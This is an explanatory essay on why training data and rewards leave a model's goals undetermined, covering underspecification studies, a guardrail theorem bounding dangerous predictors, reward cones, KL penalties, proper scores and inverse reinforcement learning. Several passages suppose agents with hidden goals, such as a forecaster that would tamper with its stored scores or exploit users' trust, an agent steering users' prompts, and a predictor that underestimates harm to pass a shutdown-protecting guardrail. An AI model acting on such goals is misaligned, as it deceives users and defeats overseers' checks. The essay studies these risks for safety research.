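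For example, β = 0.35 with D = 20 and β = 0.8 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, so the two models fit the early data equally well. But in the first, each infected person initially infects seven others, and 58% of the population is infectious at the peak. In the second, each initially infects 1.6 others, and the peak is 8%. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the arbitrary initial value of D used in the fitting procedure, and that predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude.

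They found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. The classifiers' accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The classifiers that did best on the ordinary test were not reliably the best on the altered images.

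Pairs of these classifiers also disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images, despite having almost the same accuracy. Networks at the unique optimum would not disagree on these images, but these networks had not reached it. Predictors that fall short of the optimum can have equal scores and still give different answers, even on covered cases. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs disagreed about half the time.

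D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect an eye disease from photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point of the final stage. They compared two of the networks in detail and found that their calibration was nearly identical on the four camera types that supplied the training images, but clearly different on a fifth. Testing only on the original cameras would have given no reason to prefer one network over the other.

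Language models that perform similarly can differ in what they rely on. D'Amour and colleagues trained models to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. But the correlation between the gender associations in their ratings of professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

These results predate today's large models, which are trained on far more varied data, but the reasoning does not depend on model size. Broader training data covers more contexts, but it does not determine a model's predictions in the contexts it leaves out. Reward training likewise leaves behaviour undetermined outside the training contexts, which allows goal misgeneralisation.

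### The Bayesian posterior as a target

Epidemiologists resolve the ambiguity between β and D with outside knowledge, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious. Bayesian statisticians can resolve similar ambiguities with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before they see the data. The prior then determines how to weigh hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

Requirement 3.34 of the 2026 paper, described earlier, is that the objective's only minimum be the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset. This removes the need for unlimited data and extends the target to questions unlike anything in the data, as long as they don't contradict what the system already knows. Bengio and colleagues write that generalising from training to deployment then becomes an optimisation problem.

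The drawback is that the unique answer now depends on the prior. In the earlier example of three heads in three tosses, treating every bias of the coin as equally likely gave a probability of 4/5 for another head. Starting with equal odds that the coin is fair or two-headed gives 17/18 instead. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. They state that their theorems do not establish whether the data contain enough information to identify the relevant hazards from the posterior.

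A predictor can be trained towards a posterior even though no dataset lists the right posterior probabilities, because the posterior of each hypothesis is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and three tosses all land heads, this product is 1/2 × 1/8, or 1/16, for the fair coin and 1/2 × 1, or 1/2, for the two-headed one. The two posteriors must therefore be in the ratio 1 to 8, and a training program can penalise any other ratio without tossing the coin again. The 2025 paper points to existing training methods that use this principle and whose loss is zero only at the desired probabilities. More computation can then bring the predictor closer to its target without more data.

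Requirement 3.34 is a specification for a future system. Ordinary language-model training does not meet it, because its minimum on finite data is the table of observed frequencies. Rare contexts also remain a problem. If the objective averages losses over questions, the minimum is unique only if every question has some weight, and with so many questions most weights must be tiny. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that questions relevant to safety together receive at least a fixed share of the weight.

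### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training always stops at some positive loss. Many predictors can have that loss, and having a unique minimum does not determine which one training will produce. Theorem 5.26 in the 2026 paper is about the chance that training produces a dangerous one.

Developers choose a harmful event H, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. A guardrail withholds any answer whose release would, by the predictor's own estimate, raise the log-odds of H by at least a set amount. (Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, say from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000.) Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Since the guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates, a dangerous predictor typically has to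 underestimate harm in many cases.

Next, they sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their loss. The theorem states that, at any step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the parameters are still random. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share within a band. The probability of a dangerous predictor is therefore at most R_shell times C_bad in whichever band training reaches, so the average over all bands is also at most that product. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which is no restriction.

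The theorem is therefore reassuring only if both numbers are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but don't prove. For R_shell, they argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgments about each user, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

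This is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Independence is doubtful for a neural network, which uses the same parameters to answer every question. A single mistaken generalisation, such as treating flattery as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a hundred had made that generalisation, one in a hundred would make all 10,000 errors.

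An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, in which each predictor in a band corresponds to a direction in a space with one dimension for every independent way of deviating from the posterior. If there are a million dimensions and 10,000 of them matter for the harm, a random direction has on average 1% of its squared length in those 10,000, and the chance that it has 2% or more is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹. So if a predictor is dangerous only when its errors are unusually concentrated in those dimensions, danger is extremely rare among random directions. But the networks in a real band may not be spread evenly. According to the paper, dangerous predictors may no longer be rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes, because many predictors are found there.

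R_shell is also hard to measure. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so researchers cannot sample them to find out how many low-loss predictors are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

The theorem only assumes that C_bad exists. The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after its predictions are used. Such training therefore doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors over others with the same loss. It could still favour them by accident if danger correlated with something that affects the optimiser, such as the size of the gradients. Researchers could check for this by testing whether such features predict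 which networks in a band are dangerous.

Even the perfect posterior is safe only if the guardrail is adequate, which is a further assumption. Many answers that each raise the risk by an acceptable amount could together raise it by an unacceptable one. The definition of danger also uses the posterior's estimate of the harm, which can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker result that does not assume C_bad is small. As the predictor approaches the posterior, the system's risk approaches that of the posterior behind the same guardrail. This result holds only in the limit, so it does not rule out dangerous predictors along the way.

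## Why maximising reward does not single out a goal

Log loss scores the probability distribution a predictor outputs, which is also what its users want from it. A reward function takes states and actions as inputs, not the agent's goal, so the goal can affect the reward only through the actions it leads to. Two agents that take the same actions in the same states therefore receive the same reward, however different their goals are.

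How much this matters depends on how many goals lead to the same actions. In any problem with finitely many states and actions, there are infinitely many such goals, because expected reward is linear in what the agent does.

### Linearity and the cone of rewards

One way to work out an agent's expected total reward is to count. For each state s and action a, let η(s, a) be the number of times the agent can expect to take that action in that state, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. Then

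expected total reward = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a).

These counts make up the policy's occupancy measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to turn the search for a best policy into a geometry problem.

A robot starts at its charging dock, and at each step it can stay where it is or move between the dock and the kitchen. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the discounted counts always add up to 10.

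| Policy | At dock, stay | At dock, leave | In kitchen, stay | In kitchen, leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the kitchen and stay | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Keep moving back and forth | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

If a robot chooses at random between staying and leaving, its counts are a weighted average of these three rows, so the possible counts form a triangle with the rows as its corners. In larger problems the triangle becomes a polytope, a solid with flat faces and many corners. The expected reward is a linear function on this shape, so it always reaches its maximum at a corner, and sometimes along a whole edge or face. Changing the rewards slightly usually leaves the maximum at the same corner.

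Suppose developers give the robot a reward of 1 for each step it spends resting in the kitchen. The three policies then earn 0, 9 and 0. A different reward function subtracts 1 for each step that begins at the dock, which gives the policies −10, −1 and −5.26. Going to the kitchen and staying there is best under both, although the first rewards resting in the kitchen and the second only penalises being at the dock. If the house also had a bedroom, a robot maximising the second reward could just as well rest there.

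If two rewards both make a policy optimal, so does their sum, and so does any positive multiple of either. A set with this property is a cone. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write the cone for a policy with occupancy η* as all the rewards R for which

R · (η* − η) ≥ 0 for every possible occupancy η.

The cone always includes a constant reward, which is the same whatever the agent does. A robot that gets 1 at every step receives a total of 10 under all three policies, so this reward is consistent with any behaviour. Kim and colleagues treat it as a degenerate solution that methods for inferring rewards from behaviour have to exclude.

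Counting policies also shows that maximising reward does not single out a goal. With n states and m actions there are mⁿ deterministic policies, and for every reward at least one of them is optimal. Rewards can vary continuously, so at least one policy must be optimal for infinitely many of them. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, by contrast, each true distribution has a different best report.

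The slack also helps developers, because a slightly wrong reward produces exactly the right behaviour if it lies in the same cone as the right one. Karwowski and colleagues varied the difference between the true reward and the training reward in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of their experiments, stronger optimisation first raised the true reward and later lowered it. Their explanation is that the policy eventually moves to the corner that maximises the training reward, and this corner does not maximise the true reward if the two rewards point in sufficiently different directions.

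### The umbrella

A single decision shows the ambiguity. Suppose an agent loses c by carrying an umbrella and L by getting wet, and the chance of rain is p. If it leaves the umbrella behind, it loses pL on average, so an agent that minimises its expected loss takes the umbrella when p is greater than c/L.

Suppose two agents each lose 10 units of utility by getting wet, while carrying the umbrella loses the first agent 3 units and the second 4. Their thresholds are then 0.3 and 0.4. If the forecasts in training are always 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, both agents leave the umbrella at home at 0.1 and 0.2 and take it at 0.6 and 0.9. So does any agent with a threshold of at least 0.2 and below 0.6. No number of extra training days with these four forecasts would distinguish these agents. On a day with a forecast of 0.35, the first agent takes the umbrella and the second does not. If the developers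 lose 3 units by carrying the umbrella and 10 by getting wet, the second agent's choice loses them 3.5 on average instead of 3.

Observing the agent's decisions at every forecast between 0 and 1 would determine its threshold, but still not its two costs. An agent with costs of 6 and 20 also has a threshold of 0.3. The two agents always make the same decisions about umbrellas, but they can differ in other decisions. If rain were certain and neither had an umbrella, the agent that loses 20 by getting wet would pay 15 for a taxi, but the one that loses 10 would not.

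Maximising reward does not determine an agent's beliefs either. An agent that doubles every probability it hears (up to a maximum of 1) and has a threshold of 0.6 takes the umbrella on the same days as an accurate agent with a threshold of 0.3, so a mistaken belief and a mistaken goal can cancel out. Elliott and Lieli (2010), in *Predicting Binary Outcomes*, proved a general version of this for yes-or-no decisions. Knowing the true probability is sufficient for making the best decision but not necessary, because any estimate on the correct side of the threshold leads to the same action. A bank deciding whether to grant loans can therefore use a model that is wrong about most probabilities, as long as its estimates fall on the correct side of the threshold. But this also makes it harder to infer what an agent believes or values from its decisions.

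### Decisions as scoring rules

We can turn the umbrella problem into a scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability q of rain, the agent uses q to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and the forecaster's loss equals the agent's. If q is above 0.3, the agent carries the umbrella and the loss is 3 whether or not it rains. If q is 0.3 or less, the agent leaves the umbrella behind, and the loss is 10 if it rains and 0 if it does not.

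This rule is proper because an honest report leads the agent to the action with the lowest expected loss. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, prove that the same holds for any agent that chooses among finitely many actions in response to a forecast of a yes-or-no event. But the rule is not strictly proper, because reports of 0.35, 0.6 and 0.99 all lead to the same action and so to the same loss. The lowest expected loss is the smaller of 3 and 10p, so its graph has two straight pieces that meet at p = 0.3. The converse of their lemma also holds, so every proper rule whose graph consists of finitely many straight pieces matches some agent's decision problem.

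The flat stretches disappear if the price of the umbrella varies. Suppose getting wet is a loss of 2, and someone draws the price uniformly at random between 0 and 2 after hearing the forecast q. The agent takes the umbrella if the price is below 2q. Averaged over prices, its loss is q² on a dry day and (1 − q)² + 1 on a wet one. Apart from the extra 1 on wet days, which no forecast can change, this is the half Brier score, so the best report is unique. The half Brier score is therefore, up to that constant, the average loss over umbrella decisions with every possible threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues show that any bounded proper rule for yes-or-no events is, in effect, a weighted mixture of rules that each have one threshold. A strictly proper rule puts some weight on every range of thresholds, whereas a reward depends only on the decisions that arise in training.

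The true probabilities are the best advice for an agent with any goals, so developers can train a predictor without first deciding whose goals it will serve. But when predictors are imperfect, the one with the better score can be worse for some agents. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a forecaster who always gives a probability of 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time about an event that happens half the time. The forecaster's half Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But an agent that can win 0.9 or lose 0.1 by betting on the event, and win 0.1 or lose 0.9 by betting against it, earns an average of 0.3 per round by following the forecaster and 0.4 by following the constant forecast.

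### Several policies for one reward

A reward can also have more than one optimal policy. In a maze with two equally near exits, it is optimal to use either one or to choose between them at random. Policies can also differ in states they never reach. A robot that always stays at the dock has the same occupancy measure whatever it would do in the kitchen. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that many policies can share one in this way.

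Different actions usually tie only by coincidence. In the umbrella problem, they tie only if the chance of rain is exactly c/L. Elliott and Lieli likewise find that more than one set of decisions is optimal only in rare cases, whereas different models commonly produce the same decisions. Removing every tie would make the optimal policy unique, but many rewards would still make that policy optimal.

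### Penalties that make the policy unique

Developers who train a chatbot on human ratings usually start from a base model π₀ and maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from it:

E[r(y)] − β D(q‖π₀).

Here q is the new model's distribution over answers y, D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that exactly one distribution maximises this objective:

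q*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a proof in one step, which is to rewrite the objective as

−β D(q‖q*) + β ln Z.

Only the first term depends on q. It is never positive, and it is zero only when q = q*. The same property of the divergence makes log loss strictly proper.

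Suppose the base model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 1. Without a penalty, any mixture of the last two answers is optimal. With a penalty weight β of 1, the only optimal distribution is 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29. With β at 0.1, the first answer's probability is almost zero and the other two get 0.6 and 0.4, which keeps the 3-to-2 ratio they had in the base model. If the base distribution is uniform, the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus, which is common in reinforcement learning outside language models.

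Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty turns reward maximisation into an approximate Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, a language model trained to maximise reward would produce only its highest-rated text, even if the ratings were perfect. Training with the penalty is close to predictive training, but the two minimise the divergence in opposite directions. Predictive training minimises the divergence from the data to the model, which is large when the model gives low probability to text that occurs in the data. Training with the penalty minimises the divergence from the model to the target q*, so the main source of loss is text that the model produces but q* makes very unlikely. In both cases, there is one best distribution if the model can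 represent the target exactly.

Real training may not follow the theory closely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. At a given distance from the base model, training with the penalty gave a higher score on the reward used in training but no higher score on the true reward.

The exponential formula also offers the best case against the claim that behaviour leaves the reward open. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve it for the reward:

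r(x, y) = β ln( q*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x),

where x is the prompt. In the example with β at 1, the first term gives −0.62, 0.38 and 0.38, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 1 shifted down by 0.62. So the exact probabilities of a perfectly trained model, together with π₀ and β, reveal how much more reward one answer earns than another. A deterministic policy reveals far less, because it only shows which action is best.

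Some ambiguity remains. If β is unknown, doubling both the reward and β gives the same policy. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt also leaves the policy unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 1 for three answers to a prompt lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 10, 11 and 11. This is harmless while the model can't affect which prompts it receives. But if it could influence what users ask next, a model whose goal matched the second set of rewards would have a reason to steer them towards that prompt.

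### Proper scores as rewards

Developers can also use a strictly proper score as the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper on training language models to reason about their uncertainty, contrasts proper scoring rules for a model's stated confidence with the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual reward pushes probabilities towards certainty.

*SanSi* (2026) corrects this by subtracting the probability that the model gave to its answer. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence then earns −0.9. A correct one earns 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 20%. Reinforcement learning treats each reward as a fixed number when it computes an update, so the average update pushes the probability of answer k by an amount proportional to

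p(k) − q(k),

where p is the target distribution and q is the model's. The push is zero when the two match, and the updates follow the gradient of the Brier score. In three runs, this training gave calibration errors of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064. Supervised training gave 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079, and the two methods' accuracy never differed by more than a percentage point.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, used a proper score to train a forecasting agent that acts as well as predicts. The agent searches a news archive, reads articles, runs calculations and then reports a probability for each outcome of a future event. Its reward is the negative Brier score, plus a small penalty for badly formatted output. They trained it on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, and it forecast most of them from several dates before the outcome was known. On new events in one benchmark,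 its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%.

If nothing available to the agent leaks the outcome, only one set of reports maximises the expected score. Suppose the whole archive supports a probability of 0.8, the articles the agent found support 0.6, and the agent reports 0.7. The difference between 0.8 and 0.6 is an information gap, and the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 is a reporting gap. The expected shortfall in the score is the sum of the penalties for the two gaps, averaged over questions. It is zero only if the agent always reports the probability that the whole archive supports. Maximising the score therefore determines what the agent reports but not how it searches, because different sets of articles may support the same probability.

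Giving different models the same articles lets us measure the two gaps separately. Four models, including two that had no part in the training, all forecast better from the articles the trained agent found than from those the original model found, by 0.011 to 0.016 on the Brier score. When both had the same articles, the trained agent's forecasts beat the original model's by about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from reporting.

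Even when the reward is proper, the training algorithm can shift the optimum away from the true probability. GRPO, a popular method, samples several attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that the subtraction is harmless but that the division can move the optimum. If the true chance of rain is 0.7 and the reports vary slightly around 0.7, the Brier score varies 7/3 times as much on dry days as on wet ones. The division therefore shrinks the updates from dry days more, which raises the effective target to about 0.84. As the reports move towards this target, the target moves even closer to certainty. In the experiments, the division made the probabilities steadily worse but hardly changed the accuracy, so developers who tracked only accuracy would have missed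 the problem.

### A unique policy with many possible goals

Reward training can identify behaviour about as well as log loss identifies probabilities. But a penalty or a proper score selects only a distribution over outputs, and networks with different goals, or no goals, can produce that same distribution.

Three forecasting agents could all report the best-supported probability on every training question while having different goals. The first values accurate forecasts, the second values a high recorded score, and the third values its users' trust, which it could later exploit. All three receive the maximum expected reward, so further training on the same questions would not favour one over another. They behave differently when the second agent gets access to the file that stores the scores, or when the third meets a question on which a false answer would benefit it. Recovering the reward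 from the policy would not distinguish them, because it would return the Brier score, which the developers chose themselves.

This argument shows that choosing a better-behaved reward doesn't determine what an agent values. It does not by itself rule out hidden goals in predictors, because networks trained on log loss can also differ internally while giving the same answers.

### Penalties towards an imitator

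Even when a KL penalty makes the optimal policy unique, that policy can be bad. The penalty measures how far the new policy departs from the base model, which only approximates the people whose behaviour it learned. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because of this approximation, the penalty can fail to prevent bad behaviour.

Suppose people never take some action, but the base model gives it a probability of 1 in 22,000. In predictive training, this mistake adds only about 0.00005 nats to the expected loss. An agent that always takes the action incurs a KL penalty of ln 22,000, or about 10 nats, relative to the base model. A modest KL budget allows that, although the agent's divergence from the actual people is infinite.

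The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours those with short programs. A few added lines can make a program that imitates people correctly switch to maximising reward after some event. If the event has never happened, the two programs have predicted the data equally well, so the data cannot rule out the longer one. If the added lines take 20 bits, the imitator must give the longer program roughly a millionth of the shorter one's weight. After the event, an agent can switch to maximising reward with a one-time increase of about 14 nats in its KL divergence from the imitator, and continuing to do so adds little more.

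More data helps very little. It makes the simplest event that has not yet happened harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The data still leaves out cases where the possible goals differ, just as the umbrella agents never saw the forecasts at which their thresholds differed.

They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and they used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play the teacher, rewarding it for how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and because an empty reply counted as neutral, the agent reliably received a reward of 0.5. Starting the silence used most of the KL budget,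 and continuing it used little. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

The experiment supports part of the theory. It shows an agent using a small budget to switch to simple behaviour unlike a human teacher's. It does not show an agent waiting for an unprecedented event, and Cohen and colleagues say their models were too weak for that. The theorem is about an imitator that no computer could run.

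One proposal is to penalise divergence from a more cautious imitator. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns, and it asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the correct description of the human demonstrators is among those hypotheses, any action they would never take gets a probability of zero, and no finite limit on divergence allows it. The requests for help become rare over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

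## Which goals fit the same behaviour, and what narrows them down

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In 1964, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of this problem when he asked whether someone who knows an optimal policy can recover the costs it minimises. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) described the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, this set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour, as all constant rewards do. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This rule gives a single answer, but the behaviour alone does not determine it.

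### Potential shaping

Developers often add rewards for intermediate steps so that an agent learns faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to do this without changing which policies are optimal. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with zero for any state that ends the task. Then replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

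where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a robot moves between a dock, a hall and a kitchen, and the task ends when it reaches the kitchen. The original reward is 10 for entering the kitchen and 0 for everything else. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 5 in the hall and 0 elsewhere.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dock to hall | 0 | 4.5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 10 | 5 |
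| Hall to dock | 0 | −5 |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stay at the dock | 0 | 0 |

Going straight from the dock to the kitchen is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the shaped one. Along any route, the formula adds each state's potential when the robot arrives and subtracts the same discounted amount when it leaves. These terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is subtracted from the value of every route from that state. Shaping therefore doesn't change which route is best.

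Without the subtraction, a robot that received 4.5 each time it entered the hall would do better by moving back and forth between the dock and the hall forever, which would be worth 23.7, than by going straight to the kitchen, which would be worth 13.5. Under the shaped reward, each round trip from the dock to the hall and back is worth exactly zero.

The same choices are optimal under both rewards even if someone moves the doors, as long as the discount factor stays the same, so reading the shaped reward as the robot's goal could mislead someone into thinking that the robot values halls almost as much as kitchens. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace this equivalence back to work by Porteus in 1975. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than such shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number can lead to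 a suboptimal policy.

### What optimal and noisy behaviour determine

In a single known environment, many more rewards fit the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out the exact range of rewards that fit several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2023).

For an agent that always acts optimally, they proved that a reward R fits if and only if there is some assignment of values Ψ(s) to states such that

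E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action. An observer can therefore choose the state values freely and then make each inferior action worse by any positive amount.

In the robot's case, the original reward gives the hall a value of 10 and the dock a value of 9. Going back to the dock from the hall is a mistake as long as the reward for doing so is below 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9. That reward could be 0 or −1,000, and the robot would go to the kitchen either way. Suppose the kitchen door jams and the hall floods, so that every further step in the hall has a reward of −10. The robot then returns to the dock if the reward for going back is 0, but stays in the flooded hall if it is −1,000, because staying forever gives a total discounted reward of −100.

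An agent's occasional mistakes reveal more about its goal. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's value relative to the best available action and β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. With β at 1, the robot in the hall goes to the kitchen 66% of the time, stays 24% of the time and goes back 10% of the time. From the ratio of 66% to 10%, we can infer that the value of going back is 1.9 lower than that of going to the kitchen, which rules out the penalty of 1,000.

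Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same. The same theorem holds for agents that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus.

For example, suppose a drinks machine gives tea or coffee with equal probability. An agent that values each drink at 1 presses the button as often as one that values tea at 2 and coffee at 0. If someone refilled the machine with just coffee, only the first agent would still have a reason to press the button.

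Skalse and colleagues showed that a reward can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still give an action any average reward at all in a new environment, wherever the transition probabilities differ from the old ones. Suppose the machine now gives tea 60% of the time. An agent that values tea at −54 and coffee at 56 used to expect 1 from each press, like the other two agents, but now expects −10.

The values in this example are extreme, and capping the size of rewards would reduce the problem. The theorem also requires rewards to depend on the next state, because rewards that depend only on the current state and action cannot be redistributed. But many goals do concern results, as when people press the button because they want a drink.

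Human ratings are another source of data. The table shows what remains unknown about the reward even with unlimited data from each source in one environment.

| Data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | The values of states, and how much worse each inferior action is |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for transitions that never occur |
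| Noisy comparisons of parts of episodes | Only the rewards for impossible transitions |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete episodes | The same as for noisy comparisons of complete episodes, plus the scale of the rewards |

Noise in a rater's choices also helps, because it shows how much better one clip is than another. If a rater picks the better clip 73% of the time in one pair and 95% of the time in another, the difference in quality is about three times as large in the second pair. A rater who never makes mistakes reveals only the order. They would rank three episodes worth 0, 1 and 2 the same way as three worth 0, 1 and 10, though the two sets of values imply different attitudes to a gamble between the worst and the best. Inferring the size of a difference this way depends on the exact form of the noise, and real raters may not follow it.

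These comparisons reveal preferences the raters already had. A developer who uses them to train a chatbot gets a better reward function, but this does not establish the chatbot's own goal.

### When rationality is also unknown

A chess player who loses every game may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this ambiguity in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy. An observer who knows the whole policy π must find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

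Any reward can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. Watching for longer doesn't narrow down the reward, since the observer already knows everything the person would do. Acting on the person's behalf is also risky, because for any policy the observer adopts, some reward that fits the behaviour makes that policy's shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

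The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person values nothing and follows π regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π recommends, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
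- The person gets −1 for doing whatever π recommends, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

In the simplest pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces π. A few more lines of code turn π into any of these three pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest pair. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its input also takes very little code, so a person's true reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

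Armstrong and Mindermann go on to argue that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They call this claim a conjecture and don't prove it. But the proved results are enough to defeat a preference for simplicity, because the true pair can be only slightly simpler than the absurd ones, if it is simpler at all. (All of this assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is one character long.)

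People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as rational, and that these do not come from observation alone. For artificial agents, researchers can also examine the computations that produce the behaviour, which the theorems do not cover.

Methods for inferring rewards therefore have to assume something about how an agent plans. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect every such assumption to be somewhat wrong about how people plan. They describe experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate assumptions reduced those errors.

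### Decisions under uncertainty

Given a reasonable assumption about planning, the right observations can rule out many goals. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Four losses could matter, one for each combination of treating or not treating and heart attack or no heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell prove that only one number c, calculated from these losses, affects the doctor's choices. An optimal doctor treats the patient when the probability of a heart attack is at least c, the same kind of threshold rule that the agents with umbrellas followed for rain.

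If every case is obvious, all sensible doctors make the same decisions and c could be anything between 0 and 1. Borderline cases reveal it. To estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, an observer needs about

ln(2/δ) / (kε)

decisions, where k measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then k is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, the observer needs about 740.

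The method also works for some doctors whose decisions aren't optimal. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best decisions possible with that information. An observer who knows this can still recover c from about the same number of decisions. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor uses, recovery requires a further technical condition, and the number of decisions that guarantees it grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

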